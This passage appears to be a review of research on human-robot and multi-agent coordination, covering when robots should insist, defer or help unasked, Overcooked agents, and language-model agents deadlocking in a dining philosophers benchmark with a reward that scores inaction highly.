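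The comparison with human pairs is also loose. The researchers point out that people sometimes overpower each other or miss a partner's hard goal too, but they don't give success rates for human pairs on the same task. Another useful comparison would have been a robot that always turns passive in a conflict. Al-Saadi and colleagues built one in 2023 that helps actively while the forces agree and goes back to following when they don't.

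### Estimating how willing the person is to change

The experimenters set the tray robot's level of commitment before each trial, regardless of who held the other end. In *Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks*, Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa (2017) instead let the robot decide how long to insist by estimating how willing its partner is to change plan.

In their example, a person and a robot called HERB carry a table out of a room. They can turn the table so that HERB faces either toward the door or away from it. Facing the door is better because HERB's sensor then has a view of the way out, but the person doesn't know this. The model gives each person an adaptability, α, which is the probability that they will switch to the robot's plan at the next step after a disagreement.

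HERB begins by treating five values of α, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, as equally likely. Each time the person insists, low values become more likely. If we ignore the model's small allowance for random moves, one refusal lowers the average estimate from 0.5 to 0.25, and a second lowers it to about 0.17. HERB weighs this estimate against how much better its own plan is and how bad a delay would be, then either keeps turning the table its own way or gives in.

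The experiment took place online, and 69 people supplied usable answers. They clicked buttons to turn a table in a video, and if they and HERB chose different directions, the table didn't move. The researchers nudged people towards the worse plan by telling them that the table was already turned slightly that way, and they excluded anyone who preferred HERB's plan from the start. Each person worked with one of three robots:

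- A fixed robot always insisted on its own plan. Everyone eventually gave in, since there was no other way to finish.
- An adaptive robot used the model. With this one, 57% of people switched to the better plan.
- A cross-trained robot learned the person's preference by swapping roles with them. Here, 26% switched.

People rated the adaptive robot as more trustworthy than the fixed one (p = 0.048), but they were no more satisfied with the teamwork. They trusted the adaptive robot no less than the cross-trained one, within a margin of half a point on a five-point scale. In an earlier account of the experiment, *Formalizing Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation* (Nikolaidis, Kuznetsov and colleagues, 2016), one participant called the fixed robot "stubborn". Others excused the robot's behaviour, guessing that it couldn't move backwards.

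The adaptive robot therefore traded some of the better outcomes for trust. This only makes sense if the robot's plan really is better, which the researchers built into the task. A robot that wrongly rated its own plan as better would use the same method to steer people away from a good one. The gain in trust also rests on a single statement and is barely statistically significant.

*Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (2017) found a similar trade-off when a person and a program controlled a robot together. People performed worst when the program always helped them towards the goal they had chosen, and trusted it least when it always headed for the best goal. They performed better with an adaptive program than with one that always followed their choice, and trusted it more than one that always headed for the best goal.

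### When people learn that the robot gives in

In a pilot with 30 people, the robot HERB used a model that assumed people remember only the previous step. In 23% of the samples, the person and HERB kept switching plans at the same time, and some of the people affected were strongly dissatisfied. When a person went back to their original plan, HERB's model treated this as willingness to adapt, because the plan matched what HERB had just been doing. Extending the assumed memory to three steps corrected this error.

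The researchers had hoped that people who saw HERB give in would trust it more and later give in to it in turn. In a repeated version with 43 people, trust rose among the 23 who had insisted on their own plan, but so did their confidence that their plan worked. Only three of them switched to HERB's plan in the second half.

Another 58 people carried the table and then met HERB in a simulated hallway, where both had to choose a side. Of those who had held out over the table, 79% held out again in the hallway, while only half of those who had adapted did so again. One person explained, "I knew that the robot would change if I stood my ground." So a robot that gives in may teach people to insist. But some of these people were probably already stubborn, and behaviour over the table explained only about 12% of the variation in the hallway.

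### Choosing a goal by predicting the response

HERB disagrees with a person and observes how they respond. *Towards Proactive Safe Human-Robot Collaborations via Data-Efficient Conditional Behavior Prediction* (Pandya, Wang and colleagues, 2023) has the robot predict the response before it chooses a goal. The robot uses conditional behaviour prediction, which makes a separate forecast of the person's behaviour for each choice the robot could make. This is a form of cooperative prediction, applied to goals instead of paths.

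Let h be the goal the person is leaning towards, h′ the goal they end up choosing and r the robot's goal. The forecast is:

p(h′ | r) = Σ p(h′ | h, r) × p(h)

The sum runs over every goal the person might currently be leaning towards. The program estimates p(h) from how the person has moved so far. The other term, p(h′ | h, r), depends on a score, and goals with lower scores are more likely. With the weights from the simulations, the score is:

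2 × (distance from the person to h′) − 0.9 × (distance from h′ to r) + 2 × (distance from h′ to h)

People are thus more likely to choose a goal that is close to them, far from the robot's goal and close to the one they already had in mind. These weights describe fairly determined people. If the robot heads for the goal a person wants, the person is forecast to be more likely to switch than stay only if the other goal is closer to them by more than 55% of the distance between the two goals.

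The robot uses these forecasts to choose its own goal. If the person seems to have decided, the robot is courteous and chooses the goal that makes them most likely to keep theirs. If no goal explains the person's movements well, the robot treats them as undecided and tries to influence them, picking the goal that should lead to the shortest total distance for both. An earlier version of the courtesy rule was meant to leave the whole forecast unchanged, but in simulation it made both parties keep switching goals.

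The researchers tested this with 22 people and analysed the data from 21. Participants steered a figure on a screen by moving a hand in front of a camera, and collected diamonds alongside a virtual robot. They played four 45-second games with each of three robots. The naive robot went for the diamond nearest to it and ignored the person. The reactive robot went for the nearest diamond that it inferred the person didn't want. The proactive robot used the forecasts.

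| | Naive | Reactive | Proactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals reached by the team | 18.9 | 15.2 | 17.1 |
| Average hesitation before moving | 0.95 s | 1.2 s | 0.87 s |
| "It accounted for the goal I wanted" (out of 5) | 2.1 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| "I often changed my goal because of it" (out of 5) | 3.7 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| Ranked first | 19% | 33% | 47% |

The reactive robot, the most deferential, did worst. People felt that it took their wishes into account, but they hesitated longest with it, and the team reached a fifth fewer goals than with the naive robot. Because the reactive robot bases its choice on the person's movements, people can predict little about what it will do until they have moved. The naive robot did not take people's wishes into account, but it was easy to predict, so people could work around it.

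The proactive robot kept most of the naive robot's speed and seemed nearly as considerate as the reactive one. It is less clear that people liked it best. The rankings correspond to ten people preferring it and seven and four preferring the other two, a split that could easily arise by chance (p is about 0.28). People also didn't find any of the robots significantly easier to work with.

Pandya and colleagues also report that the interactions were safe 99.96% of the time, but that figure is the share of tenth-of-a-second steps without a collision. The calculation assumes 84 games, in which there were 13 collisions, or about one every six or seven games. Collisions on a screen are harmless, but a robot arm reaching for the same part as a worker would need to collide much less often.

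## Helping before being asked

A robot helping someone lay a table has the same goal as that person, so they don't compete over who passes first or where to carry a tray. The robot still has to decide when to start. If it waits for a request, the person may do work that the robot could have done, but if it starts unasked, it may do something the person didn't want. Deadlock arises only if each expects the other to start, for instance when a person with full hands waits for the robot to notice and the robot waits to be told.

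### Three rules for starting

Baraglia, Cakmak and colleagues (2016), in *Initiative in Robot Assistance during Collaborative Task Execution*, had 18 people prepare food trays with PR2, a two-armed robot on the other side of the table. Only the robot could touch the objects nearest to it, and one of those objects belonged on the tray, so nobody could finish alone. Each person worked with the robot under three rules:

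- On request, the robot moved an object only when the person said, "Robot, can you help me?"
- When needed, it predicted the next steps of the task and stepped in if one took longer than expected.
- Whenever possible, it acted as soon as it had something useful to do that didn't conflict with what the person was doing.

The paper calls the second rule "reactive" and the third "proactive", although the robot acts unasked under both.

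| | On request | When needed | Whenever possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's moves, four-object task | About half | 1.17 | 2.17 |
| Robot's moves, six-object task | About half | 1.56 | 3.00 |
| People who liked this rule best | 4 | 1 | 13 |
| People who liked it least | 3 | 14 | 1 |

Teams finished significantly faster when the robot, a PR2, helped whenever it could than when it waited for a request. Helping whenever it could was not clearly faster than helping only when needed, because people move objects much more quickly than the PR2 does. People spent the most time idle when the robot waited for a request, since they had to ask and then wait to see which object it would pick. A request that named the object might have shortened that wait.

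People who controlled when the robot helped gave it about half the work, and a few had it do everything it could. The robot that helped whenever possible did a similar share without being asked, which may explain why people rated the quality of the interaction about equally under these two rules.

The preference for help whenever possible is unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.002). But when Baraglia and colleagues asked directly whether the robot should take the initiative, 12 people said yes and 6 preferred to keep control, a split that could easily arise by chance.

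The middle rule, under which the robot helped only when needed, did worst. Some people called the robot "lazy" or "hesitant", and one said she had moved more slowly than usual to give it time to help. She was waiting for the robot while it waited for a sign that she was stuck. The robot's timer ended such waits. The request rule has no timer, so a person who didn't know they had to ask could have waited indefinitely for the object on the robot's side.

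The set-up also suited a slow robot. People had to record every step on a tablet, which gave PR2 time to act and kept them occupied while it moved. Help may be worth more to someone who is busy. Edgar, McWilliams and Scheutz (2023) found that when people's mental workload was high, performance was better with a proactive robot teammate than with a reactive one.

### An escape room with a robot that joins in

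Unrequested help can be more distracting when it is spoken. In *When May I Help You?*, Vitry, Maeder and colleagues (2026) put pairs of people in an escape room with NICO, a child-sized humanoid robot that runs on a large language model. The pairs had 45 minutes, plus an optional 15, to solve four puzzles in order and find a computer password. NICO could look up facts about objects in the room but didn't know the solutions.

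With 14 pairs, the robot answered only when someone said its name. The paper calls this version reactive, though it is closest to Baraglia's robot that helped on request. With another 14 pairs, the proactive version responded to everything anyone said and asked how the pair were getting on if 90 seconds passed without an interaction. Both versions also gave timed hints, so a pair that never asked for help would still get some.

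The proactive robot averaged 98 interactions per session, compared with 29 for the reactive one. Overall, average ratings of the robot and average puzzle times did not differ significantly between the two versions. Of the pairs with the reactive robot, 13 of 14 solved the room, compared with 10 of 14 with the proactive robot. The paper reports p = 0.077 for this difference, but it counts 56 individuals even though partners succeed or fail together. Counting pairs instead gives a p-value of about 0.33.

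Vitry and colleagues then split the participants by their experience with robots.

| Group and measure | Reactive robot | Proactive robot |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced: robot's intelligence | 3.70 | 2.95 |
| Experienced: time for puzzle three | 599 s | 247 s |
| Inexperienced: robot's competence | 5.19 | 7.67 |
| Inexperienced: discomfort | 3.44 | 2.59 |

Experienced people therefore rated the reactive robot as more intelligent, while inexperienced people rated the proactive one as more competent and felt less discomfort with it. The intelligence and competence ratings come from different questionnaires with different scales, and the competence questions put more weight on responsiveness.

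The large difference in times for puzzle three was in the experienced group, who were faster with the proactive robot even though they rated it as less intelligent. People had to name various robots placed around the room. Vitry and colleagues suggest that experienced people tried to name them from memory, and that the proactive robot overheard their guesses and could confirm them.

However, the paper's group sizes don't match some of its results. It lists 16 experienced people with the reactive robot and 20 with the proactive one, and 12 and 8 inexperienced people, respectively. But its effect size for puzzle three (d = 1.42) fits groups of about 12 and 7, not 16 and 20. The finding that experienced people felt more discomfort with the proactive robot can be reproduced exactly with groups of 12 and 8. The same check on several of the other splits gives the sizes the paper states. The paper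 may have swapped only the two sets of group sizes, but if it swapped the groups themselves, the puzzle-three result would belong to the inexperienced people.

Even with the right labels, these results are only suggestive. The researchers also split people by experience with escape rooms, experience with language models, and extraversion. Testing twelve outcomes in each half of four splits makes 96 comparisons, and about five would be significant by chance. The paper reports 18 significant results, but some groups had only five people, and the analysis treats partners as independent, which makes significant results more likely.

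In one of the other splits, people used to language models took longer to solve puzzle two with the proactive robot, averaging 906 seconds compared with 581 with the reactive one. The robot had no special information about that puzzle, so its extra talk may mostly have distracted them. The same group was faster with the proactive robot on puzzle four, but only pairs who got that far could record a time, and those pairs were probably better than average.

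Vitry and colleagues conclude that people prefer a robot that supplies what they lack, so newcomers want guidance and confident people want a robot that waits. That would be useful to know, but testing it would require an experiment with enough newcomers and enough confident people.

### Preparing for a person's choice or trying to change it

A robot can also use a prediction to fit in with a person's plan or to suggest a different one. Domínguez-Vidal and Sanfeliu (2024), in *Anticipation and Proactivity*, call the first anticipatory and the second proactive. Both kinds of robot act early, but the anticipatory one also defers to the person's choice.

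One study compared a reactive, an anticipatory and a proactive robot as each approached a person for a handover. The person, who was carrying an object, and the robot started 5 metres apart, with obstacles that left at least four routes between them. The reactive robot headed for where the person's hand was. The anticipatory robot headed for where it predicted the hand would be 2.5 seconds later. The proactive robot made the same prediction, but if the person was taking a very long route, it told them about a shorter one and asked which they preferred.

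Each of the 24 volunteers met all three robots. The anticipatory robot scored significantly higher than the reactive one for comfort and for its contribution to fluency. The proactive one scored higher for its contribution to performance and seemed more humanlike. When people had to choose, they thought the task ran faster and more smoothly with the anticipatory robot, which never interrupted them. They split evenly on whether the anticipatory or the proactive robot suited the task better overall.

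One volunteer said they didn't know which robot they preferred. The anticipatory robot quickly adapted to what they wanted, while the proactive one would speak up if they did "something stupid", as a person would. People in the experiment had little reason to value that warning, because a longer walk across a laboratory doesn't matter much.

Bo, Bejarano and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Proactivity*, tried to make the suggestion without interrupting. Their robot predicts which of four meeting points the person is heading for and also finds the one closest to itself. It then aims for a position in between:

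target = γ × closest point + (1 − γ) × predicted point

The weight γ, between 0 and 1, depends on how the directions to the two points compare. If γ is 0.75 and the points are 2 metres apart, the robot aims between the points, half a metre from the one it prefers. The person can see that the robot is heading somewhere else and may change course. If the person and the robot still disagree, the robot can slow down and ask.

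In an experiment with 30 people, the researchers grouped the paths people took with the proactive robot. In 54% of the trials in this analysis, people first headed for an outer meeting point, then switched to one nearer the robot without being asked. In 30%, the robot gave way and went to the person's point, and in 16% it had to ask. People also reported that the proactive robot influenced their decisions more than the other two did. But the analysis covered only the proactive robot, so it doesn't show how many people would have changed course anyway.

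Trials with the proactive robot took 8.3 seconds longer on average, although the paper describes the method as improving efficiency. Participants rated the proactive robot's speed as no less appropriate and its suggestions as better. One participant first thought the robot was going to the wrong place, then realised it was guiding them. As in the earlier handover study, participants had no clear overall preference for the proactive robot.

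### When the robot guesses wrong

In the handover experiments, people could ignore a bad suggestion, but dealing with a robot that has already put a cereal bowl in the wrong place takes more effort. *Robots That Take Initiative* (Patel and Chernova, 2026) sets out a framework for measuring that effort.

They define three levels of proactivity by what the robot has to work out. At the lowest, it knows both the person's goal and how they will pursue it. At the middle level it knows only the goal, like Baraglia's robot with its plan of the finished tray. At the highest it knows neither, and must infer from past behaviour what would be useful. Its benefit is:

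ΔV − ΔC

ΔV is the change in the value of the goals achieved, and ΔC is the change in effort, both compared with what would have happened without the robot. Unwanted help raises ΔC because somebody has to correct it.

Earlier tests mostly compared a robot's predictions with a fixed record of what a person did. That misses the effects of a mistake, because the recorded person carries on as if the bowl were still in the cupboard. Patel and Chernova instead simulated people who respond. Each follows a realistic household routine, and when the robot moves an object in a way that doesn't match the person's next planned move, a language model picks one of three responses:

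- Accept it and leave the object where it is.
- Undo it by putting the object back.
- Redirect it by taking the object to where the person will need it.

The table shows the results as percentages of the moves the person would have made alone. Net moves saved are the moves the robot spared the person minus the extra moves needed to undo its mistakes. Disrupted moves are ones the person still made but had to change, for example because the bowl wasn't where they expected. SLaTe-PRO and STREAK are earlier programs that predict where people will move objects, and GAP is Patel and Chernova's program. The "perfect forecast" is given the person's future moves.

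| Program | Net moves saved | Moves disrupted |
|---|---|---|
| SLaTe-PRO | 2.1% | 18.1% |
| STREAK | −159.9% | 10.6% |
| Language model alone | −174.5% | 62.1% |
| GAP | 17.7% | 11.7% |
| Perfect forecast | 44.4% | 8.2% |

With STREAK, a person who would have moved 100 objects alone had to make about 160 additional moves. On a standard accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1, STREAK's score fell from 0.68 on the fixed records to 0.002 with the responding person.

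Patel and Chernova explain this as a feedback loop. A wrong move creates a situation absent from the robot's training data, which makes its next move more likely to be wrong. In their mathematical model, the chance of an error starts at ε and rises by k after each one, so the robot errs at every step after (1 − ε)/k errors. If the chance starts at 10% and rises by 5 percentage points each time, that takes 18 errors. The model is pessimistic because it doesn't allow the robot to recover. GAP can partly recover by learning which of its moves people accept and by holding back from repeating one they have just rejected.

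For every 100 moves, GAP saves about 18 and disrupts about 12, so it helps overall as long as each disruption adds less effort than about 1.5 ordinary moves. Searching several cupboards for a bowl could easily take more effort than that. For SLaTe-PRO, the limit is about 0.1 ordinary moves. The reported precision figures also imply that about 40% of GAP's moves weren't ones the person needed, partly because GAP acts even on predictions with an estimated probability only slightly above 10%.

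With a simpler simulated person who follows the routine and never responds to the robot directly, GAP saved 31% of moves and STREAK saved 20% instead of adding work. The size of STREAK's failure therefore depends heavily on how the language model simulates people. The model was also told to minimise effort, which gave the simulated person no reason to undo a move out of irritation or a wish to be left alone. Patel and Chernova call for studies with real users to check the results.

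### Whether people still feel in control

*When Should Robots Speak?* (Corlade, 2026), a bachelor's thesis, directly tested whether unrequested help makes people feel less autonomous. Groups brainstormed about campus life with Pepper, a humanoid robot. In some groups Pepper joined in when people went quiet or seemed to struggle, and in others it spoke only when addressed. Participants' sense of autonomy didn't differ significantly between the two conditions. Corlade takes this as a sign that joining in does little harm, but a nonsignificant difference is weak evidence for that. Groups with the proactive robot came up with more ideas (7.7 compared with 5.8), though the difference fell just short of significance.

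Automation does seem to weaken people's sense of control when they share control of a robot with a program. *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (2025) reports that 24 participants felt less in control as the program did more of the work, while performance improved. A middle setting kept performance close to the best while preserving people's sense of control. Shared control changes the result of a person's own actions, whereas a robot that adds an idea or puts a cup on a tray leaves those actions alone, which may explain the difference.

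People can also feel in control of a robot that acts by itself. In *Preserving Sense of Agency*, Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025) asked people to rate household robots with four levels of autonomy. Autonomy generally reduced people's sense of control, as did having a third party program or operate the robot. But users largely kept their sense of control when they had programmed the robot themselves, in effect asking for its help in advance, even though it then acted without further instructions.

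*Control Without Control* (2026) describes people who felt in control of assistive robots without giving commands, because the robots seemed to respond to what they were doing. That feeling weakened when a feeding robot offered a bite too early. A few people preferred to open their mouths as a deliberate signal, so even well-timed help doesn't suit everyone. *Two ways to make your robot proactive* (Buyukgoz, Grosinger and colleagues, 2022) reviews an experiment in which people preferred a robotic shopping assistant with a medium level of proactivity to one with a high or low level.

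Robots have to watch people to know when to help. In *Towards Fluent Interaction with Cyber-Physical Architecture* (2026), people who imagined living with a robotic wall wanted it to help proactively, but they worried about surveillance and about the wall misreading them. Many of their scenarios therefore had the user start the interaction.

On this evidence, unrequested help doesn't necessarily make people feel less in control, at least in short sessions where the robot does its own part of a shared task. People are more cautious when a mistake could be serious. Participants in the household study wanted considerably more control over preparing a snack for a child with allergies. Patel and Chernova's evaluation can't capture this concern because it gives nearly every action the same penalty, and its simulated person can always put the bowl back.

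## Simulated kitchens and shared forks: deadlock among learned agents

Two helpers in one kitchen also have to get past each other, which is part of the challenge in the video game Overcooked. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) made a simplified version of the game in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* to test whether agents that work well together also work well with people.

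Two cooks move around a grid of squares. To serve a soup, they put three onions in a pot, let them cook for 20 time steps, put the soup on a dish and take it to the serving counter, which earns both of them 20 points. At each step, a cook can move in one of four directions, use whatever is in front of it or do nothing. The five kitchens present different problems. In Cramped Room, the cooks collide easily because they share a tiny space. Coordination Ring has a single loop of free squares, so cooks going round it in opposite directions meet head-on, like two robots in a corridor.

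Some of the agents learned by self-play, which means trial and error with a copy of themselves. Others learned in a group of three. A third type practised with a program that imitated people. The researchers had recorded about 16 games between two people in each kitchen and divided them into two sets. They used one set to train this program and the other to train a separate one for testing.

The agents that had practised only with each other did very well together but much worse with the test imitation. Sixty people recruited online then each played all five kitchens with one type of agent. The agent that had practised with the imitation outscored the other two types in three kitchens and roughly matched the better of them in the remaining two.

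However, Carroll and colleagues excluded 41 games, including many in which people made little effort to cook and mostly watched the agent or got in its way. They suspect these people were testing the agent's limits. With the uncooperative games included, the lead over self-play was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.06). Excluding these games makes sense for comparing cooking skills, but it also removes the people who most deliberately blocked the agent.

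The researchers describe their observations of how agents and people got in each other's way as speculative. In Coordination Ring, the self-play agents usually acted as if everyone would go round in one particular direction. They kept colliding with people coming the other way until the person, being more flexible, gave way. The agent that had trained with the imitation sometimes kept to the shorter route, for instance when taking a plate to a finished soup, but it usually adapted to the person's route when carrying onions.

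Agents trained by self-play also waited needlessly. In a kitchen with two pots, they used only the top one, and waited for the person to deliver soup from it while the person was busy filling the bottom one. The person could keep working, so this wasn't a deadlock.

### Imitation people who stand still

Behaviour cloning imitates people by training a program on recorded play to predict a player's next action in each situation. The program copies pauses as faithfully as useful moves, without any information about why players paused.

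Mahlau, Schubert and Rosenhahn (2024), in *Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games*, found that 58% of the recorded actions were "do nothing", so a program that never moved would predict more than half of them correctly. They suspect that the game ran too fast for people to react at every step. They didn't test this, and some people may have been waiting for soup to cook or for their partner to move. Clones trained on these recordings stay in one place most of the time.

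Carroll and colleagues had already noticed that clones got stuck, for example by repeatedly walking into each other. They added a rule that makes a clone take a random action if it has been in the same position for three or more steps. The random action breaks the symmetry and may clear the way, but the rule doesn't establish who should go first, and the clone may walk straight back. The rule also depends only on position, so it can't distinguish a blocked cook from one waiting beside a pot. Carroll and colleagues report that the rule had no noticeable side effects.

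In their experiments with planning programs, they saved computing time by making both the planner and the imitation person always choose their single preferred action. Without any randomness, the pairs often fell into loops that lasted for the rest of the game and earned them few or no points.

Lou and colleagues later changed the clones further by removing the "stay" action completely, and Mahlau and colleagues did the same to keep their results comparable. Their agent, Albatross, estimates how skilled its partner is. If the partner seems capable and is closer to the serving counter, Albatross leaves a finished soup for them and fetches the next onion. If the partner seems weak, it serves the soup itself. Albatross scored higher with the clone than earlier programs did in four of the five kitchens. But a partner that can't choose to stand still is a poor test of how Albatross would treat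 a person who pauses. It might mistake that person's politeness for a lack of skill.

### What later work found in the kitchen

Agents trained by self-play may fail with strangers because they have learned incompatible habits, such as going round the ring in different directions, or because a stranger leaves the kitchen in a state they have never seen. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, tried to separate these explanations. They trained ten agents independently and paired each with the others. They then trained another ten, which still practised only with copies of themselves but started their games from situations that had come up when different agents played together.

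The wider practice greatly improved scores in kitchens where strangers had worked together badly. In Forced Coordination, where one cook must pass everything to the other over a counter, the average score with a stranger rose from 138 to 193, close to the 200 that agents scored with copies of themselves. It rose from 59 to 140 in Counter Circuit and from 96 to 198 in Coordination Ring. Gessler and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar situations cause most of the trouble between strangers, which makes the original game a poor test of coordination.

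That conclusion is weaker for Coordination Ring. Wider practice reduced the gap between playing with a copy and playing with a stranger from 118 points to 71, leaving 60% of it. This is also the kitchen where cooks most obviously have two equally good conventions to choose from, so cooks choosing incompatible directions could still explain much of the remaining gap.

Agents can also get stuck when nobody is in their way. Gessler and colleagues tried the agents on Carroll's demonstration website and found that they could get them stuck just by putting plates on several counters. Some agents stood in a corner, while others repeatedly put down and picked up the same onion.

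The researchers then designed kitchens in which cooks have to exchange information. In some, only one cook can see which soup to make. Pairs trained together invent signals that strangers don't know, such as putting a certain ingredient on the middle counter. Self-play agents with an unfamiliar partner sometimes stalled completely and sometimes kept delivering the wrong soup. Because mistakes lose points, their average score with strangers was below zero in four of the six new kitchens, which is lower than a pair that did nothing would have scored.

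### Five philosophers and five forks

Language models have also controlled cooks in Overcooked, but a simpler puzzle, the dining philosophers problem, makes it easier to see when they block each other. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra devised it in the 1960s. Several philosophers sit at a round table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If they all pick up their left fork at once, every fork is taken, and each philosopher waits for a neighbour who is also waiting.

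In this abstract test, the philosophers take up no space, so they can't collide, and they lose only time when they reach for a fork that someone else has taken. The classic deadlock also arises because they all grab forks in the same way, not because they are passive. If they all waited for each other, they would go hungry too, but none of them would be holding a fork.

A standard solution is to number the forks and have each philosopher pick up the lower-numbered of their two forks first. This prevents deadlock, because in a deadlock each philosopher would be waiting for a fork with a higher number than the one they held, and the numbers can't keep rising all the way round the table.

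In *DPBench*, Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026) had copies of the same language model play the dining philosophers. At each step, every copy reads which of its two forks are free and chooses to grab the left fork, grab the right fork, release what it holds or wait. If two try to grab the same fork, the lower-numbered philosopher gets it. A philosopher with both forks automatically eats and then puts them down. The default prompt includes the problem's name, an explanation of deadlock and an instruction to avoid it.

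A run lasts up to 30 steps. It counts as deadlocked as soon as all the forks are taken and nobody has two, even though someone could still put a fork down. It also counts as deadlocked if the group makes too little progress before time runs out. The table gives the results for five philosophers with the default prompt and no messages. Each model had the same number of runs in both versions, and the brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

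| Model | Runs | Deadlock, acting at once | Meals per step, acting at once | Deadlock, acting in turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 20 | 25.0% (11.2–46.9) | 0.45 | 0% (0–16.1) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20 | 55.0% (34.2–74.2) | 0.46 | 60.0% (38.7–78.1) |
| Grok 4.1 | 20 | 70.0% (48.1–85.5) | 0.44 | 25.0% (11.2–46.9) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30 | 76.7% (59.1–88.2) | 0.27 | 0% (0–11.4) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 90.0% (74.4–96.5) | 0.15 | 0% (0–11.4) |
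| Random choices | 30 | 13.3% (5.3–29.7) | 0.30 | 0% (0–11.4) |

When everyone acted at once, philosophers that chose at random had the lowest deadlock rate, because they rarely made the same move together. GPT-5.2's rate was not clearly higher. But the random philosophers served fewer meals than the groups run by GPT-5.2, Claude and Grok, which all served about 0.45 meals per step despite very different deadlock rates. Avoiding deadlock is therefore partly separate from getting work done.

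Acting in turn helps because each philosopher can see what the others have just done. A philosopher who finds one fork taken can leave the other on the table. GPT-5.2, Llama and Gemini never deadlocked in this version, but Claude did in 60% of runs.

In the deadlocked runs, Claude chose to wait in about 36% of its actions, compared with about 11% for Gemini in successful runs. Claude's philosophers waited or reached for unavailable forks, and none put a fork down before time ran out. This resembles two people holding a door for each other more than Dijkstra's classic deadlock, in which all five philosophers grab a fork at once.

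### Messages, rules and larger groups

Hasan and BusiReddyGari then varied the set-up for Gemini, the model that deadlocked most when all agents acted at the same time. Fairness in the table below is 1 if all agents eat equally often and lower otherwise.

| Change for Gemini 2.5 Flash | Runs | Deadlock | Meals per step | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 90.0% (74.4–96.5) | 0.15 | 0.83 |
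| One round of messages | 30 | 86.7% (70.3–94.7) | 0.14 | 0.88 |
| Three rounds | 20 | 0% (0–16.1) | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Five rounds | 20 | 5.0% (0.9–23.6) | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Prompt with no stated goal | 20 | 100% (83.9–100) | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Prompt to predict the neighbours' moves | 20 | 5.0% (0.9–23.6) | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Prompt to wait sometimes before grabbing | 20 | 0% (0–16.1) | 0.28 | 0.51 |
| Prompt with a fixed order for grabbing | 20 | 0% (0–16.1) | 0.73 | 0.41 |
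| Ten philosophers instead of five | 30 | 10.0% (3.5–25.6) | 1.11 | 0.66 |

One round of messages made no clear difference to how often Gemini deadlocked. Llama deadlocked more often with one round, in 93.3% of 30 runs (78.7–98.2), but the increase could be due to chance. With three rounds, Gemini deadlocked in none of its 20 runs, even though its philosophers did what they had announced only 76% of the time.

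Hasan and BusiReddyGari say that one round doesn't give the philosophers enough time to settle on different roles. The printed prompts suggest a simpler reason. In the one-round version, each philosopher seems to write a message and choose an action in the same reply, so its neighbours would read the first message only after the first grab. With three rounds, all the discussion comes before anyone acts. The difference may depend on when the messages arrive as well as how many there are. The extra discussion requires four to five times as many calls to the model.

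Changing the prompt requires no extra calls. Prompting agents to predict their neighbours' moves nearly eliminated deadlock, but the prompt also included advice to wait if everyone was likely to grab at once, so it tested more than the ability to reason about others. Random delays eliminated deadlock but slowed everyone down. The fixed order, in which even-numbered philosophers take the right fork first and odd-numbered ones take the left, produced the most meals of any change for a group of five.

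The fixed order also produced the least equal sharing, with a fairness score of 0.41. A group would score almost the same if two philosophers shared all the meals and the other three never ate. When two neighbours both reach first for the fork between them, the lower-numbered one always wins, so the fixed order can cause starvation even though it prevents deadlock.

Larger groups deadlocked less often. With ten philosophers, the rate fell to 10.0% for Gemini, 16.7% for Llama (7.3–33.6) and 0% for random choices (0–11.4), with 30 runs each. The paper's explanation is that ten philosophers are less likely to all hold exactly one fork at the same time. This explanation holds only if they vary their moves, because agents that all take the left fork first would deadlock at a table of any size.

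Hasan and BusiReddyGari conclude that whether a model deadlocks depends on the set-up, not on the model's capability. Their results show that the set-up greatly affects Gemini, but the choice of model matters too, since deadlock ranged from 25% to 90% between models with the same set-up. They tried the longer discussions and the alternative prompts only on Gemini, which had the most room to improve.

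### Scores that reward a group for achieving nothing

With no stated goal, Gemini's philosophers deadlocked in every run and never ate, yet they received a perfect fairness score because they all went equally hungry. A second paper by the same researchers, Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026), in *Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers*, examines a more serious version of this problem. It gives each group a reward:

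reward = 1.0 × N + 0.5 × M − 0.3 × V − 0.1 × I

N is 1 if the group avoids deadlock and 0 if it doesn't. M is the number of meals per turn, V is the variance in how many meals each philosopher eats, and I is the share of actions in which a philosopher chooses to wait ("think").

If nobody eats, M and V are both zero. A group that also avoids deadlock and never chooses to think then scores:

1.0 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 − 0.3 × 0 − 0.1 × 0 = 1.0

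Its members could get this by picking up forks and putting them down again. If they did nothing but think, *I* would be 1 and they would still score 0.9.

Eating can even lower the score. A run gives each of five philosophers five turns. Picking up two forks and eating takes three turns, so nobody can eat more than once. Suppose two philosophers eat and three don't, with no deadlock and no thinking. The meals add 0.5 × 2/25 = 0.04, but the variance in meals, 0.24, subtracts 0.072. The group scores 0.968, less than the 1.0 it would score if nobody ate. The reward exceeds 1.0 only if at least four philosophers eat.

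The same thing happened with real models, which took turns in a random order for 30 runs each. The last two columns are calculated from the paper's averages. The final one shows how much the meals changed the reward, including the penalty for sharing them unequally.

| Model | Reward | Deadlock | Meals per run | Effect of the meals on reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.866 | 10% | 2.6 | −0.011 |
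| Grok 4.2 | 0.848 | 10% | 1.9 | −0.023 |
| Mistral-Small 24B | 0.827 | 17% | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.676 | 30% | 2.2 | −0.008 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.454 | 53% | 1.4 | −0.002 |

Mistral's philosophers never ate, but they scored higher than those of Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. With ten and fifteen philosophers, Mistral had the highest reward of any model, at 0.994 and 0.992. With five, it chose to wait by thinking in only 6% of its actions. The rest led to no meals, which resembles livelock more than deference.

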